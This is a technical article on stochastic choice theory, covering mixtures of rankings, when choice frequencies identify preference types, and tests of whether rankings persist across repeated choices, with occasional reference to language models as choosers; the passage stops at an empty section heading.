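# Do latent preference types persist? Testing mixtures of rankings across menus, contexts and repeated choices

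## Choices, rankings and mixtures of rankings

Stochastic choice is the study of choices that vary while the options stay the same. Economists see this variation when different customers buy different things, and psychologists see it when one person answers the same question differently on different days. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who choose repeatedly between the same risky prospects repeat their own choice about 75–85% of the time on average. A language model asked the same question in many fresh conversations will often give different answers too.

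One popular way to describe the spread in choices is as a mixture of rankings. The analyst supposes several complete orders of preference, gives each a weight, and attributes every choice to one of them. These orders may correspond to real things, such as kinds of customer, moods of one person, or characters that a language model can play. Or they may only be a compact summary of how often each option was chosen, in which case calling them "types" adds no information. A good fit is not enough to tell these cases apart, and we first need some definitions.

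### From rankings to choice frequencies

A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. Three options, x, y and z, allow six rankings and three menus of two. Someone who holds a ranking picks the highest-ranked option available, so the ranking determines their choice from every menu. The table below records these choices as ones and zeros, using a layout that Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) use for the same purpose in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*. It omits the rows for the opposite choices, which only swap the ones and zeros. The heading "xzy" means x first, then z, then y.

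| Choice | xyz | xzy | yxz | yzx | zxy | zyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from {x, y} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x from {x, z} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y from {y, z} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A random utility model puts a probability on each ranking, the same probabilities for every menu, and lets the ranking drawn decide the choice. (The name comes from an equivalent version in which the options carry random numerical values, or utilities, that never tie.) Call the matrix of ones and zeros A, the column of six ranking shares ν, and the column of choice frequencies ρ. The model is then

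ρ = Aν, where the shares in ν are non-negative and sum to one.

The frequency of a choice is the sum of the shares of all rankings with a 1 in that choice's row. Suppose xyz has a share of 60% and zyx has the remaining 40%. Then x is chosen over y, x over z, and y over z, each 60% of the time. Each of the two rankings, together with its share, is a preference type in this mixture. Other shares over the six rankings would produce the same three frequencies.

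The model can be tested because the shares must stay the same for every menu. If the analyst could pick new shares for each menu, any data would fit. With fixed shares, no mixture of rankings can fit data in which x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time, and z beats x 90% of the time. Any ranking with z above x must also have z above y or y above x. The share of rankings with z above x therefore cannot exceed the share with z above y plus the share with y above x, which is 10% plus 10%, but the data require 90%. This limit is an instance of the triangle inequality. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that, for menus of two drawn from at most five options, some mixture always fits if the frequencies satisfy the inequality for every three options. With six or more options, the frequencies must also meet further conditions,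 whose number grows very fast.

Other choice patterns look just as disorderly but can still come from a mixture of rankings. If the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy each have probability one third, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each with probability two thirds. The majority choices form a cycle, although every ranking in the mixture is transitive. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, applied to a mixture instead of an electorate. Combining the most frequent choices from each menu may therefore produce an order that no type in the mixture holds, or no order at all.

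### Many choosers or one

The equation does not specify where the randomness comes from. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes a general process of drawing a "choice type" from a fixed distribution and then making that type's deterministic choices. The draw may select a person from a population or a state of mind within one person. He and Natenzon (2023) observe that the interpretation varies by field. In econometric work on demand, the probability of i over j is the proportion of consumers who prefer i, while in psychology and experimental economics it is the chance that one individual picks i when asked.

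On the population reading, every person has a fixed ranking, and chance enters only through who is sampled. The data often lack the information needed to confirm this. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, give the example of a wine store and a cheese store. We may know how many people bought Italian wine and how many bought French cheese, but not whether the people who bought the French product in one store bought the Italian product in the other. The stores' records contain choice frequencies, which count how often each option is chosen from each menu separately, but not the joint choice pattern, which counts how often particular choices from several menus occur together in one chooser or one session. Five options make ten pairs, so the choice frequencies amount to ten numbers, while the full joint choice pattern requires 1,023 numbers.

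In the individual reading, the random utility model describes one person whose choices vary. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, mention mistakes and a taste for randomising among the possible reasons. Applied to a population, the model assumes that each person is rational in the ordinary sense and that people differ. When it is applied to one person, *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out, it is no longer obvious why the behaviour should count as rational, and the model may well be loose enough to cover someone whose rationality is limited.

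Even the population reading is uncertain. Caliari and Petri (2024) prove in *Irrational Random Utility Models* that a population in which nobody maximises any preference can generate the same choices as a mixture of preferences if and only if the preferences in the mixture are sufficiently uncorrelated. The choice frequencies would then pass every test of the random utility model, even though the types would not correspond to rankings that anyone holds.

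### Fixed, drifting and redrawn types

Grant that there are rankings. One can still tell three stories about how long a chooser keeps one.

A fixed type is a ranking that a person keeps for all choices. Classical tests of consumer rationality assume fixed types, which Kashaev and colleagues describe as preferences that are perfectly correlated over time. A drifting type sometimes changes between choices. The dynamic random utility model of Kashaev and colleagues covers this case because it allows any correlation over time. In one of their examples, a consumer's taste for one good over another moves by a small random step each period. A redrawn type lasts for a single choice, and the next type is drawn independently from the same shares. Psychologists who analyse repeated choices have often assumed something close to this for statistical reasons. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative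 forced choice data* recommends placing decoy questions between all the comparisons of interest so that the analyst can treat every answer as independent.

Each story also has a version with response error, in which choices can depart from the ranking held at that moment. For example, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his co-workers let participants differ from one another, but assumed that each had one fixed preference and attributed all variation within a person to independent errors. They estimated error rates from a few per cent to more than 20%. Under this account, a person who picks each of two options about half the time must be extremely unreliable.

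The table illustrates the differences with a chooser who faces {x, y} twice and whose ranking is drawn from a 60/40 mixture of xyz and zyx. In the drifting rows, the chooser keeps the same ranking for the second choice with probability one half and otherwise draws again from the original shares. In the rows with error, each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Account | x both times | One of each | y both times |
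|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no error | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Fixed, 10% error | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Drifting, no error | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Drifting, 10% error | 41.32% | 33.36% | 25.32% |
| Redrawn, no error | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Redrawn, 10% error | 33.64% | 48.72% | 17.64% |

Under all three accounts without error, choosers pick x 60% of the time on either occasion, and under all three with error, they pick it 58% of the time. We therefore can't tell fixed rankings from redrawn ones by choice frequencies alone, but we can by looking at the same chooser's second choice.

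Whether a choice reflects an error or a new ranking depends partly on how the analyst describes it. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* describes the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, also known as the binary logit, as the most widely used account of response error. The same formula follows from a random utility model in which each option has a fixed value plus a noise term. If the noise is redrawn for every choice, each draw produces a ranking of the options. The same choices can therefore be described as coming from a fixed ranking with errors or from a ranking that is redrawn each time and followed without error.

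The label sometimes matters, because where the analyst puts the randomness determines which rankings the mixture can contain. Take choices between gambles, where the standard theory (expected utility) holds that people weight the value of each prize by its probability. Echenique and Tserenjigmid explain that if independent noise attaches to each gamble as a whole, the resulting order violates expected utility with probability one, whereas if the noise attaches to the value of the prizes, the resulting order always satisfies it.

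### How a language model comes to choose

A language model works on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from everything in its context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the current question. A sampling routine then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. When the question is "x or y?", the probabilities at the deciding token work much like choice frequencies for that menu. An ordinary model carries nothing from one conversation to another unless some system adds it to the text, so two fresh conversations that open with identical text amount to two independent draws. Within a conversation, earlier answers become part of the context and can change the probabilities for later ones. A persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a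 described character, usually comes at the start and also changes the probabilities by changing the context. In a hotel-booking experiment in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Pro took the cheapest room every time when answering as a student, so the experiment could not estimate how it traded price against other features. When answering as a business traveller whose company pays for everything, the same model weighed price against several other features of the room.

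### Three tests of a mixture component

If a ranking in a fitted mixture is more than a restatement of the choice frequencies, it should also be detectable in later choices in the same context, in choices from menus left out of the fit, or in answers obtained by another method. For a person, context means the situation or session in which the choices are made. For a language model, it means all the text the model is conditioned on.

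Persistence within a context is the most direct kind. If one ranking governs several choices, then choices by the same chooser are more closely related than the separate frequencies imply. In the example, independent answers would differ 48% of the time, and a much lower rate would show that something carries over from one choice to the next, but not what. A person may remember saying x and repeat it to be consistent, and a language model has its previous answer in its input. A moderate rate of switching also does not distinguish errors from real changes. The 49/18/33 split in the table comes from fixed types with 10% error, but the same split arises without error if xyz has a share of 58%, zyx has 42%, and the chooser draws a ranking again from these shares before the second choice about 37% of the time.

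Predicting choices from held-out menus, those the analyst did not use in fitting, tests whether the component behaves like a ranking or like a list of remembered answers. If a single ranking lies behind someone's choices of x over y and y over z, that person should also take x over z. The 60/40 mixture also implies that nobody will ever choose y from the full menu {x, y, z}, because neither type puts it first, even though y wins 60% of its contests with z. If people often choose y, those two types are wrong, however well they matched the choices from pairs. Successful prediction of the frequencies on a new menu does not show that types last, however, because redrawn types predict the same frequencies as fixed ones when the shares are the same. Testing for lasting types requires predicting a particular chooser's choices from that chooser's own earlier ones, and doing so better than the overall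 frequencies allow. Even then, a rival description, such as a single scale of values with noise, might predict just as well.

The remaining question is whether a ranking recurs when it is elicited in another way, such as by asking people for valuations instead of choices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure payment to a gamble but switch to the riskier option once both chances of winning are reduced by the same proportion. McGranaghan and colleagues found little systematic support for the effect in valuations across the whole group, but individuals whose valuations displayed it were also more likely to display it in their choices. An individual tendency can therefore recur across two methods even when they give different results for the group.

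With a language model, the obvious second method is a persona prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports separate fitted utilities for each of six personas and for the model's default Assistant character, all measured on the same 6,000-task split. The tasks at the extremes of each persona's scale were roughly what one would guess from its prompt. If the ranking under such a prompt matched a component already found in the model's answers without a persona prompt, that would be evidence that the component does not depend on one way of asking. The match would not show whether the prompt had brought back something the model was already using or had described a character clearly enough for the model to work out the same ranking from scratch.

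## Why choice frequencies alone cannot identify types

To look for a ranking in later choices, on new menus or under a persona prompt, an analyst must know which ranking to look for. Choice frequencies often cannot determine this, even with unlimited data on every possible menu, because two mixtures with no ranking in common can produce the same frequencies on every menu. Economists call this an identification problem, since data identify a distribution of types only if no other distribution could have produced the same data.

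### Fishburn's four options

Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998, and *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) builds a general theory on it. Let a and b be good hotels in the mountains and at the beach, respectively, and let c and d be poor hotels in the same two places. In the first mixture, half the customers hold the ranking abcd and half hold badc. These are mountain lovers and beach lovers, respectively, who all put comfort first. In the second mixture, half hold abdc and half hold bacd, so customers who prefer the mountains among the good hotels prefer the beach among the poor ones, and vice versa.

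The table lists what each type picks from each of the eleven menus with at least two options.

| Menu | abcd | badc | abdc | bacd | Frequencies in both mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | b | a | b | a 50%, b 50% |
| {a, c} | a | a | a | a | a 100% |
| {a, d} | a | a | a | a | a 100% |
| {b, c} | b | b | b | b | b 100% |
| {b, d} | b | b | b | b | b 100% |
| {c, d} | c | d | d | c | c 50%, d 50% |
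| {a, b, c} | a | b | a | b | a 50%, b 50% |
| {a, b, d} | a | b | a | b | a 50%, b 50% |
| {a, c, d} | a | a | a | a | a 100% |
| {b, c, d} | b | b | b | b | b 100% |
| {a, b, c, d} | a | b | a | b | a 50%, b 50% |

All four rankings put a and b in the top two places, so a choice from any menu containing a or b does not show how a customer ranks c against d. Only a choice from {c, d} shows that, and it does not show how the customer ranks a against b. Exchanging the lower halves of two rankings changes which preferences occur together but not how common each preference is.

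The difference matters when we follow the same customers across two choices. If the good hotels close, everyone who had booked a goes to c under the first mixture and to d under the second, although half of all customers end up at c in both cases.

### What the frequencies do determine

With three options, choice frequencies do identify the share of each ranking, provided that the data include the full menu. Someone who would pick x from {x, y} but not from {x, y, z} must rank z first and x second. The share of the ranking zxy is therefore the frequency of x in {x, y} minus its frequency in {x, y, z}, and similar subtractions give the other five shares.

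Even here, choice frequencies from pairs alone do not identify the types. The 60/40 mixture of xyz and zyx from the previous section has the same frequencies on all three pairs as a population with five types of 20% each, one for every ranking except zyx. The full menu distinguishes the two populations, because the first picks x, y and z with frequencies 60%, 0% and 40%, and the second with frequencies 40%, 40% and 20%.

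With four options there are 24 rankings, and 23 of their shares can vary freely because the total must be 100%. The frequencies from all eleven menus provide only 17 independent numbers. Falmagne proved in 1978 that, for any option and any set of other options, these numbers determine the share of rankings that place exactly that set above the option, regardless of the order within the set or below the option. In the hotel example, half of the customers put c directly below a and b, but the frequencies don't determine which of a and b those customers put first.

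Turansick turns this into a test by drawing each ranking as a path that starts at the full set of options and removes the best remaining option at each step until none is left. Each step carries a flow equal to the share of rankings that take it. In the hotel example, two flows enter the set {c, d}, one from customers who have just removed b and one from those who have just removed a. Two flows also leave it, one towards c and one towards d. The frequencies determine the size of each flow, but not which of the incoming customers go towards c and which go towards d. A mixture is the only one that fits its frequencies if and only if no two paths with positive flow at every step enter the same set from different sets and later separate.

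An analyst who already has a fitted mixture can run an equivalent check by looking for two rankings with positive shares that have the same group of options on top but order both that group and the remaining options differently. If such a pair exists, some other mixture fits equally well. Checking every group of four options is enough. The result depends only on which rankings have positive shares, so changing the split between abcd and badc to 90/10, for example, would not rule out other mixtures.

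The result implies that choice frequencies cannot identify the distribution over rankings in some popular models. The logit model, for example, gives every ranking some probability, so with four or more options, other distributions always fit the same frequencies. Turansick proves that, with data from every menu, the frequencies determine which types exist only when they also determine how common each type is.

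Swaps like those in Fishburn's example are the only source of the ambiguity. Caradonna and Turansick (2026) prove in *Identification in Stochastic Choice* that two distributions produce the same choice frequencies if and only if a finite sequence of simple swaps turns one into the other. The result also covers dynamic discrete choice and several models of bounded rationality, so dropping the assumption that choosers have rational rankings does not by itself remove the ambiguity.

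### What joint choices add

Now offer each customer {a, b} and then {c, d}, and record both answers together.

| Mixture and draw | a and c | a and d | b and c | b and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd and badc, fixed | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| abdc and bacd, fixed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Either mixture, redrawn | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

One pair of questions is enough to identify the right mixture if types are fixed. But if customers draw a new ranking for every choice, the joint frequencies are the products of the separate frequencies, so recording the answers together adds no information.

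The positive result also holds more generally. With four options, the share of abcd is the proportion of choosers who take a over b, b over c and c over d, as long as each chooser answers all three questions from one ranking. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows that whatever kinds of preference the analyst allows, the joint distributions of choice over every finite collection of menus determine the distribution of preferences. The proof uses the standard fact that if two probability distributions agree on every event in a family, and the overlap of any two events in the family is also in it, they agree on every event built from the family. Combinations of choices form such a family because making two of them together is itself a combination of choices.

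In this theorem, the probability of a combination of choices is the share of single preferences that would produce all of them. This assumes that each customer draws one preference and uses it for every menu, and the data may not reveal when that assumption is false. Suppose customers instead draw afresh from the first mixture, abcd and badc, before each of the six pairs. They always choose a good hotel (a or b) over a poor one (c or d), and their choices from {a, b} and {c, d} are independent. Their answers to the six pairs then look like those of customers with fixed rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc, with 25% holding each. Since no customer's choices form a cycle, the analyst would see nothing wrong and would report four fixed types, even though nobody ever held abdc or bacd.

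Types that drift between choices create another ambiguity. Suppose 75% of customers choose the same scenery both times, either the mountains twice or the beach twice. The first mixture gives this figure if customers keep their ranking for the second menu with probability one half and otherwise draw again. Fixed types with shares of 37.5% each for abcd and badc and 12.5% each for abdc and bacd give the same figure. With one choice from each menu, we therefore can't separate how long types last from how common they are. We can if we offer {a, b} twice in a row, because fixed types would always repeat their choice, while drifting types would repeat it 75% of the time.

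The theorem also assumes that people answer without error and that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, someone who holds the ranking abcd throughout will answer all six pairs in line with it only 53% of the time.

Such data are also hard to obtain, and Lin calls it "far-fetched" to suppose that anyone could observe all the joint distributions. Economists have nevertheless begun to build theories around them. *Mixture Choice Data* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2023) studies the joint distribution of a group's choices from a collection of menus and shows that suitable data can identify differences in preference and in other aspects of cognition at the same time. Dutta, Masatlioglu and Mu (2026) study random binary choice paths, which also identify the distribution of preferences uniquely, as Lin reports in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness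 of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). If such a path consists of separate choices by one person, its usefulness again depends on that person's ranking lasting from one choice to the next.

### Cycles that pass for rankings

So far every type has been a ranking, but frequencies can also conceal types that are not rankings. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, repeats an example that Birnbaum gave in 2011. A person prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a 66% of the time, and has the reverse preference in every comparison the other 34%. Both patterns are cycles with no best or worst option, so neither is a ranking.

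In the form Schramm uses, the triangle inequality from the previous section requires that

0 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

The cyclic mixture gives 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, so it narrowly passes. A mixture of the two cycles satisfies the inequality exactly when neither cycle's share exceeds two thirds.

One mixture of rankings that fits the same pairwise frequencies gives abc, bca and cab a share of 32⅔% each and divides the remaining 2% equally among cba, acb and bac. An analyst who has only these frequencies can report six types with transitive preferences for a person whose preferences are never transitive. Adding the menu {a, b, c} does not settle which description is correct, because a cyclic preference implies nothing about the choice from all three options until the analyst adds a rule for that case.

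Joint answers to the three pairs distinguish cyclic preferences from transitive rankings better, but again only if the person's state persists across questions. If it lasts through all three, every set of answers forms a cycle when the states are cyclic, and none does when they are rankings. If the person draws a new state for each question, about 33% of the sets form a cycle (0.66³ + 0.34³) in either case. A moderate number of cycles is therefore compatible with a chooser who has a transitive ranking at every moment.

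### Expected utility

Choice frequencies are enough to identify types in an important case, when people choose between lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) and maximise expected utility.

The two mixtures produce different choice frequencies on a single menu of four coin tosses between hotels: a or c, a or d, b or c, and b or d. An expected-utility maximiser with the ranking abcd picks "a or c", because it offers the better of a and b on one side of the coin and the better of c and d on the other. One with badc picks "b or d", so the first mixture divides equally between these two tosses. In the second mixture, maximisers with abdc pick "a or d" and those with bacd pick "b or c".

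Customers make this one choice using a single drawn ranking, so the coin tosses separate the mixtures even if customers draw a new ranking every time they choose. The tosses show which tastes occur together at a given moment, but not whether a customer will still have that combination at the next choice.

Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that at most one distribution of expected-utility preferences can fit a full set of choice frequencies over lotteries. In the proof that Lin sketches in the 2020 paper, the central step is to mix two menus of lotteries into a third. An expected-utility maximiser's choice from the third menu reveals their choices from the other two, so researchers can infer the joint choice pattern from the frequencies without recording it directly.

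Lin (2026) gives a different proof for money prizes. Suppose, for example, that the prizes are £0, £50 and £100, and that the values of £0 and £100 are fixed at 0 and 1. A person's attitude to risk then depends only on u, the value they give to £50. They prefer a 40% chance of £100 to a sure £50 exactly when u is below 0.4. If 30% of people take the gamble, then 30% have u below 0.4, and varying the chance of winning reveals the whole distribution of u.

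With two middle prizes, say £30 and £60, each person has two numbers, and knowing the distribution of each number separately does not show which values occur together. But the value of a lottery that gives £30 or £60 with equal chances is the average of the two numbers, so choices between it and gambles on £100 show how that average is distributed. Other comparisons give the distribution of every other weighted sum. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums determine the joint distribution.

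### How far uniqueness extends

People systematically violate expected utility, so Lin examines what happens under several more realistic theories, assuming throughout that the prizes are money and that everyone prefers better chances of more money.

Gul's 1991 model of disappointment aversion has one parameter, β, besides the values of the prizes. A positive β reduces the appeal of any prize worth more than the lottery as a whole. Choice frequencies still uniquely determine the joint distribution of β and the prize values. Lin's proof uses lotteries over the best and second-best prizes. Only the best prize can be worth more than such a lottery, so β affects only that prize. Changing the odds between the two prizes reveals weighted sums of quantities that contain β, and an argument similar to the one above then recovers the joint distribution.

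Weighted expected utility gives each prize a positive weight w as well as a value u, and evaluates a lottery with probabilities p by

V(p) = Σ u w p / Σ w p.

Whether choice frequencies identify the distribution of types depends on the number of prizes. With three prizes, two numbers describe a person, and the frequencies determine the distribution of every weighted average of the two, which is enough to identify their joint distribution. With four prizes, four numbers describe a person, and the frequencies no longer determine the distribution of every combination. Lin constructs two different distributions over these four numbers that produce the same choice frequencies on every menu, and extends the construction to any larger number of prizes.

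Both theories belong to a broader class, betweenness preferences, under which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Uniqueness fails for this class even with only three prizes. Lin's counterexample applies Fishburn's swap to lotteries. It takes two people, cuts their preferences at the middle prize, and exchanges the parts below the cut. The new pair produces the same choice frequencies as the original pair on every menu, but the joint choices differ. For two suitable menus, one combination of choices has probability zero for the original pair and one half for the new one.

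A model with few parameters can still fail to have a unique distribution of types, as weighted expected utility with four prizes shows. Lin also points to an earlier theorem for a model of ambiguity, where choice frequencies identify the distribution even though a person's set of beliefs can take infinitely many numbers to describe. Why frequencies identify the distribution in some models but not others is still an open question.

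### Is the restriction a discovery or an assumption?

Every uniqueness theorem of this kind must severely limit the preferences that can appear together in the mixture. With five options there are 120 rankings but only 49 independent frequencies, so an analyst who fixes a list of types and lets their shares vary freely can include at most 50 types. With nine options the maximum is 1,794 of 362,880, less than half a per cent. Chambers and Turansick derive tight bounds of this sort in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* and show that the admissible fraction of rankings rapidly approaches zero as options are added.

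A common restriction is single crossing. The analyst orders the options, for instance from safest to riskiest, and requires that the types can be lined up so that once one type prefers the earlier of two options, every later type does too. Apesteguia and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a given order of the options, at most one such mixture fits the choice frequencies. But Turansick applies the condition to Fishburn's example and finds that the mixture depends on the order chosen. The order a, b, c, d gives the types abcd and badc, while the order a, b, d, c gives abdc and bacd. Both mixtures fit the same frequencies perfectly.

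For the hotels, most people would choose the first order, since a taste for mountains probably extends from good hotels to poor ones. That may well be right, but it relies on the analyst's prior knowledge of tourists. Such knowledge need not be very detailed. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2026) assume only minimal, qualitative knowledge of how each type makes choices, and find that aggregate data identify the types if and only if their behaviour differs sufficiently.

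Some restrictions on mixtures cannot be tested, even in principle, with frequencies that a random utility model can produce. Lin describes a result by Suleymanov (2024), who defines a subclass of mixtures in which exactly one member produces each set of these frequencies. Restricting attention to this subclass picks one mixture from the many that fit, but the uniqueness of the answer is no evidence that the types in it exist.

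Expected utility is different, because some choice frequencies do contradict it. But frequencies consistent with expected utility don't show that anyone maximises it. Lin constructs a population choosing among lotteries over three prizes, which different people may rank in different orders. Nobody in it maximises expected utility, but the violations go evenly in all directions and cancel out, so the choice frequencies on every menu equal those of a population of expected-utility maximisers. Applying Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem to these frequencies would give a unique distribution of types, but nobody in the population would belong to any of those types.

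Joint choices can expose the mistake. A person might choose between lotteries p and q, and then between the same two lotteries after each is mixed half-and-half with a third lottery, r. An expected-utility maximiser who keeps one preference will choose the same way both times, whereas some members of Lin's population will switch. But someone who maximises expected utility in each choice, with a newly drawn preference each time, will sometimes switch too, so a switch counts against expected utility only if the preference lasted across both menus.

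## Testing whether rankings are fixed, changing or redrawn for every choice

Joint choices show which tastes go together only if a chooser's ranking stays the same from one menu to the next. To test whether it does, researchers need panel data, in which each chooser makes a sequence of choices. They draw up several sequences of menus, assign them to choosers at random, and record each choice and its place in the sequence.

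Random assignment matters because the models below assume that the distribution of rankings is the same whichever menus people face. If beach lovers tended to get certain menus, a difference in who answered would look like a change of taste. The test also needs more than one sequence of menus. As Kashaev and colleagues point out, a model in which rankings may change freely fits any data from a single sequence, because the analyst can give each chooser a new ranking at every step. A model with fixed rankings can fail even on a single sequence, for instance when someone picks x over y and then y over x.

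### Three hypotheses about pairs of rankings

With three options and two periods, each chooser has one ranking per period. There are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the hypotheses differ in how they distribute choosers over these pairs.

If types are fixed, only the six pairs that repeat a ranking, such as xyz followed by xyz, can have positive shares. If types are redrawn, a pair's share is the product of the shares of its two rankings. For example, if 60% of draws give xyz and 40% give zyx, the pair "xyz, then zyx" has a share of 24%. The dynamic random utility model of Kashaev and colleagues permits any distribution over the 36 pairs.

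Fixed types and redrawn types are both special cases of the dynamic model, but neither is a special case of the other. Each has only five shares that can vary freely, compared with 35 in the dynamic model. It therefore makes sense to test the dynamic model first. If the data reject it, letting rankings change in some other way will not explain the data either, as long as the distribution of rankings is independent of the menus. If they do not reject it, the researcher still has to test whether one of the special cases fits too.

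### The persistence share

In the earlier examples of drifting types, choosers kept their ranking with probability one half and otherwise drew again. More generally, they keep it with probability L, the persistence share. Types are fixed when L = 1, are redrawn for every choice when L = 0, and drift for values in between.

Take the hotel guests from the four-option mixture, half with the ranking abcd and half with badc, and offer them {a, b} and then {c, d}. Half of them start with abcd and choose a. Those who keep this ranking go on to choose c, and those who draw again choose c half the time. The joint probability of a and c is therefore

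½ × [L + ½(1 − L)] = (1 + L)/4.

At L = 0.6, the probability of choosing a and c is 0.40, and so is the probability of choosing b and d. The other two pairs, a with d and b with c, each have probability 0.10. A mixture of fixed types could again give the same four probabilities, so the researcher also needs to offer {a, b} twice. Guests with L = 0.6 then repeat their choice (1 + L)/2 = 80% of the time.

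The calculation also works for unequal shares. If a proportion p of choosers pick x on each of two occasions, then

P(x twice) = Lp + (1 − L)p², so L = [P(x twice) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

L is the ordinary correlation between the two answers when x is coded as 1 and the other option as 0. Every two-option menu should give the same L. If {a, b} gives 0.9 and {c, d} gives 0.2, one part of the ranking lasts longer than another, and a single persistence share is the wrong description.

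Even a good estimate of L from two choices does not show that anyone's ranking lasted. The table compares three populations of guests who face {a, b} four times. In the first, everyone keeps their ranking with probability 0.6 at each step. In the second, 60% of guests never change and the others draw afresh every time. In the third, everyone draws afresh every time, but with a personal leaning. Half draw abcd about 89% of the time and badc otherwise, and the other half do the reverse.

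| Population | 1st and 2nd choices agree | 1st and 3rd choices agree | All four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drifts, L = 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 51% |
| 60% fixed, 40% redrawn | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| All redrawn, with personal leanings | 80% | 80% | 62% |

Two choices cannot distinguish these populations. A third can identify drift, because drifting choices become less alike the further apart they are in the sequence. A fourth is needed to distinguish people who hold one ranking from people with a strong leaning, and even then the difference is only three percentage points. This is why parametric models of persistence rely on longer sequences.

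### What the dynamic model rules out

The dynamic model has no single L, and it may seem too flexible to test. But it does have testable consequences, which follow from the single-period matrix A. With the rows for the opposite choices included, A has six rows and six columns for three options and three menus of two. The dynamic model for two periods is

ρ = (A ⊗ A)ν,

where ρ now lists the joint frequencies and ν the shares of the 36 pairs of rankings. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. A row of the result stands for a choice in each period and a column for a ranking in each period. The entry is 1 only if the first ranking produces the first choice and the second ranking the second. The matrix has 36 rows and 36 columns for two periods and 216 of each for three, but the analyst only has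 to work out the small one.

The triangle inequality extends to two periods in the same way. For a single period, consider

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z).

This expression equals 1 for the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy and 0 for the other three, so it gives the combined share of the first three. The triangle inequality requires that neither this share nor the share of the remaining rankings be negative. With two periods, the same sums and differences of joint frequencies give the shares of choosers who stay in each group of three rankings and who move from each group to the other. None of these four shares can be negative, and with fixed types the two shares for moving must be zero. Kashaev and colleagues call the resulting inequalities dynamic triangle conditions.

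Some of the conditions apply the triangle inequality to the second choices of people who made the same first choice. Suppose half of all choosers pick z from {x, z} in the first period. In the second period, 90% of this group choose x over y, but only 30% choose x over z and 30% choose z over y. No mixture of rankings can produce this, because the triangle inequality limits the share choosing x over y to 60%, the sum of the other two. If the corresponding frequencies among the other half of choosers are 10%, 70% and 70%, every overall frequency in the second period is 50%, so the violation shows up only in the joint frequencies of first and second choices.

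#### "Stability" is not stable preference

The dynamic model also implies a condition that Kashaev and colleagues call stability, which requires that the menu people face in one period not change how often they make any given combination of choices in the other periods. If 60% of people choose x from {x, y} after seeing {x, z}, then 60% must also do so after seeing {y, z}. Despite its name, the condition does not test whether anyone's preferences are stable. It holds even if people draw a new ranking for every choice, but fails if their tastes change because of what an earlier menu contained.

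The condition has several names. *Dynamic Random Choice* (Li 2022) uses a slightly weaker form called Marginal Consistency. Li's data are choice probabilities in each period given the history so far, so earlier choices cannot depend on the last menu, and Li does not need to impose this separately.

Analysing each period by itself can miss a failure of stability. In an example by Kashaev and colleagues, the share of consumers choosing a certain group of goods in the first period is one half if one budget follows and one third if another does. The frequencies for each sequence fit an ordinary random utility model, and so can their average, but no distribution over changing preferences fits the joint data. Conversely, if tastes shift between periods, an analyst who pools the choices without their dates may reject the random utility model even though everyone followed a ranking in every period.

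#### Spending data and D-monotonicity

For spending data, Kashaev and colleagues derive a condition called D-monotonicity (D for difference). Suppose a shopper faces one of two budgets in each period, with different prices. Some bundles on each budget, which we call shared, would also have been affordable on the other with money to spare. The rest are exclusive. A shopper with a consistent ranking never picks a shared bundle on both budgets, because each choice would show a preference for that bundle over the other. Everyone who would pick a shared bundle on budget 2 must therefore pick an exclusive one on budget 1. If P(E) is the probability of an exclusive choice on budget 1 and P(S) is the probability of a shared choice on budget 2, then P(E) − P(S) is the share of shoppers who would pick an exclusive bundle on both budgets, so it cannot be negative.

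Over two periods, the corresponding calculation is a difference of differences:

P(E, E) − P(E, S) − P(S, E) + P(S, S) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the share of shoppers who would pick exclusive bundles on either budget in both periods. Suppose the four probabilities are 40%, 35%, 35% and 20%, and that P(E) is 60% and P(S) is 40% in each period. Each period looks fine on its own, but the joint frequencies imply a share of minus 10%.

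Kashaev and colleagues prove that, with two budgets per period, D-monotonicity and stability together are necessary and sufficient for the dynamic model. The joint frequencies then also identify the share of every pair of types, so the analyst can calculate how many shoppers kept the same type. The model also limits how many people can make contradictory choices. If the same two budgets are available in both periods, the proportion of people who pick a shared bundle on budget 2 and then a shared bundle on budget 1 cannot exceed the proportion who pick an exclusive bundle on budget 1 and then an exclusive bundle on budget 2. If types were fixed, nobody would make the first pair of choices.

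#### When three options are enough

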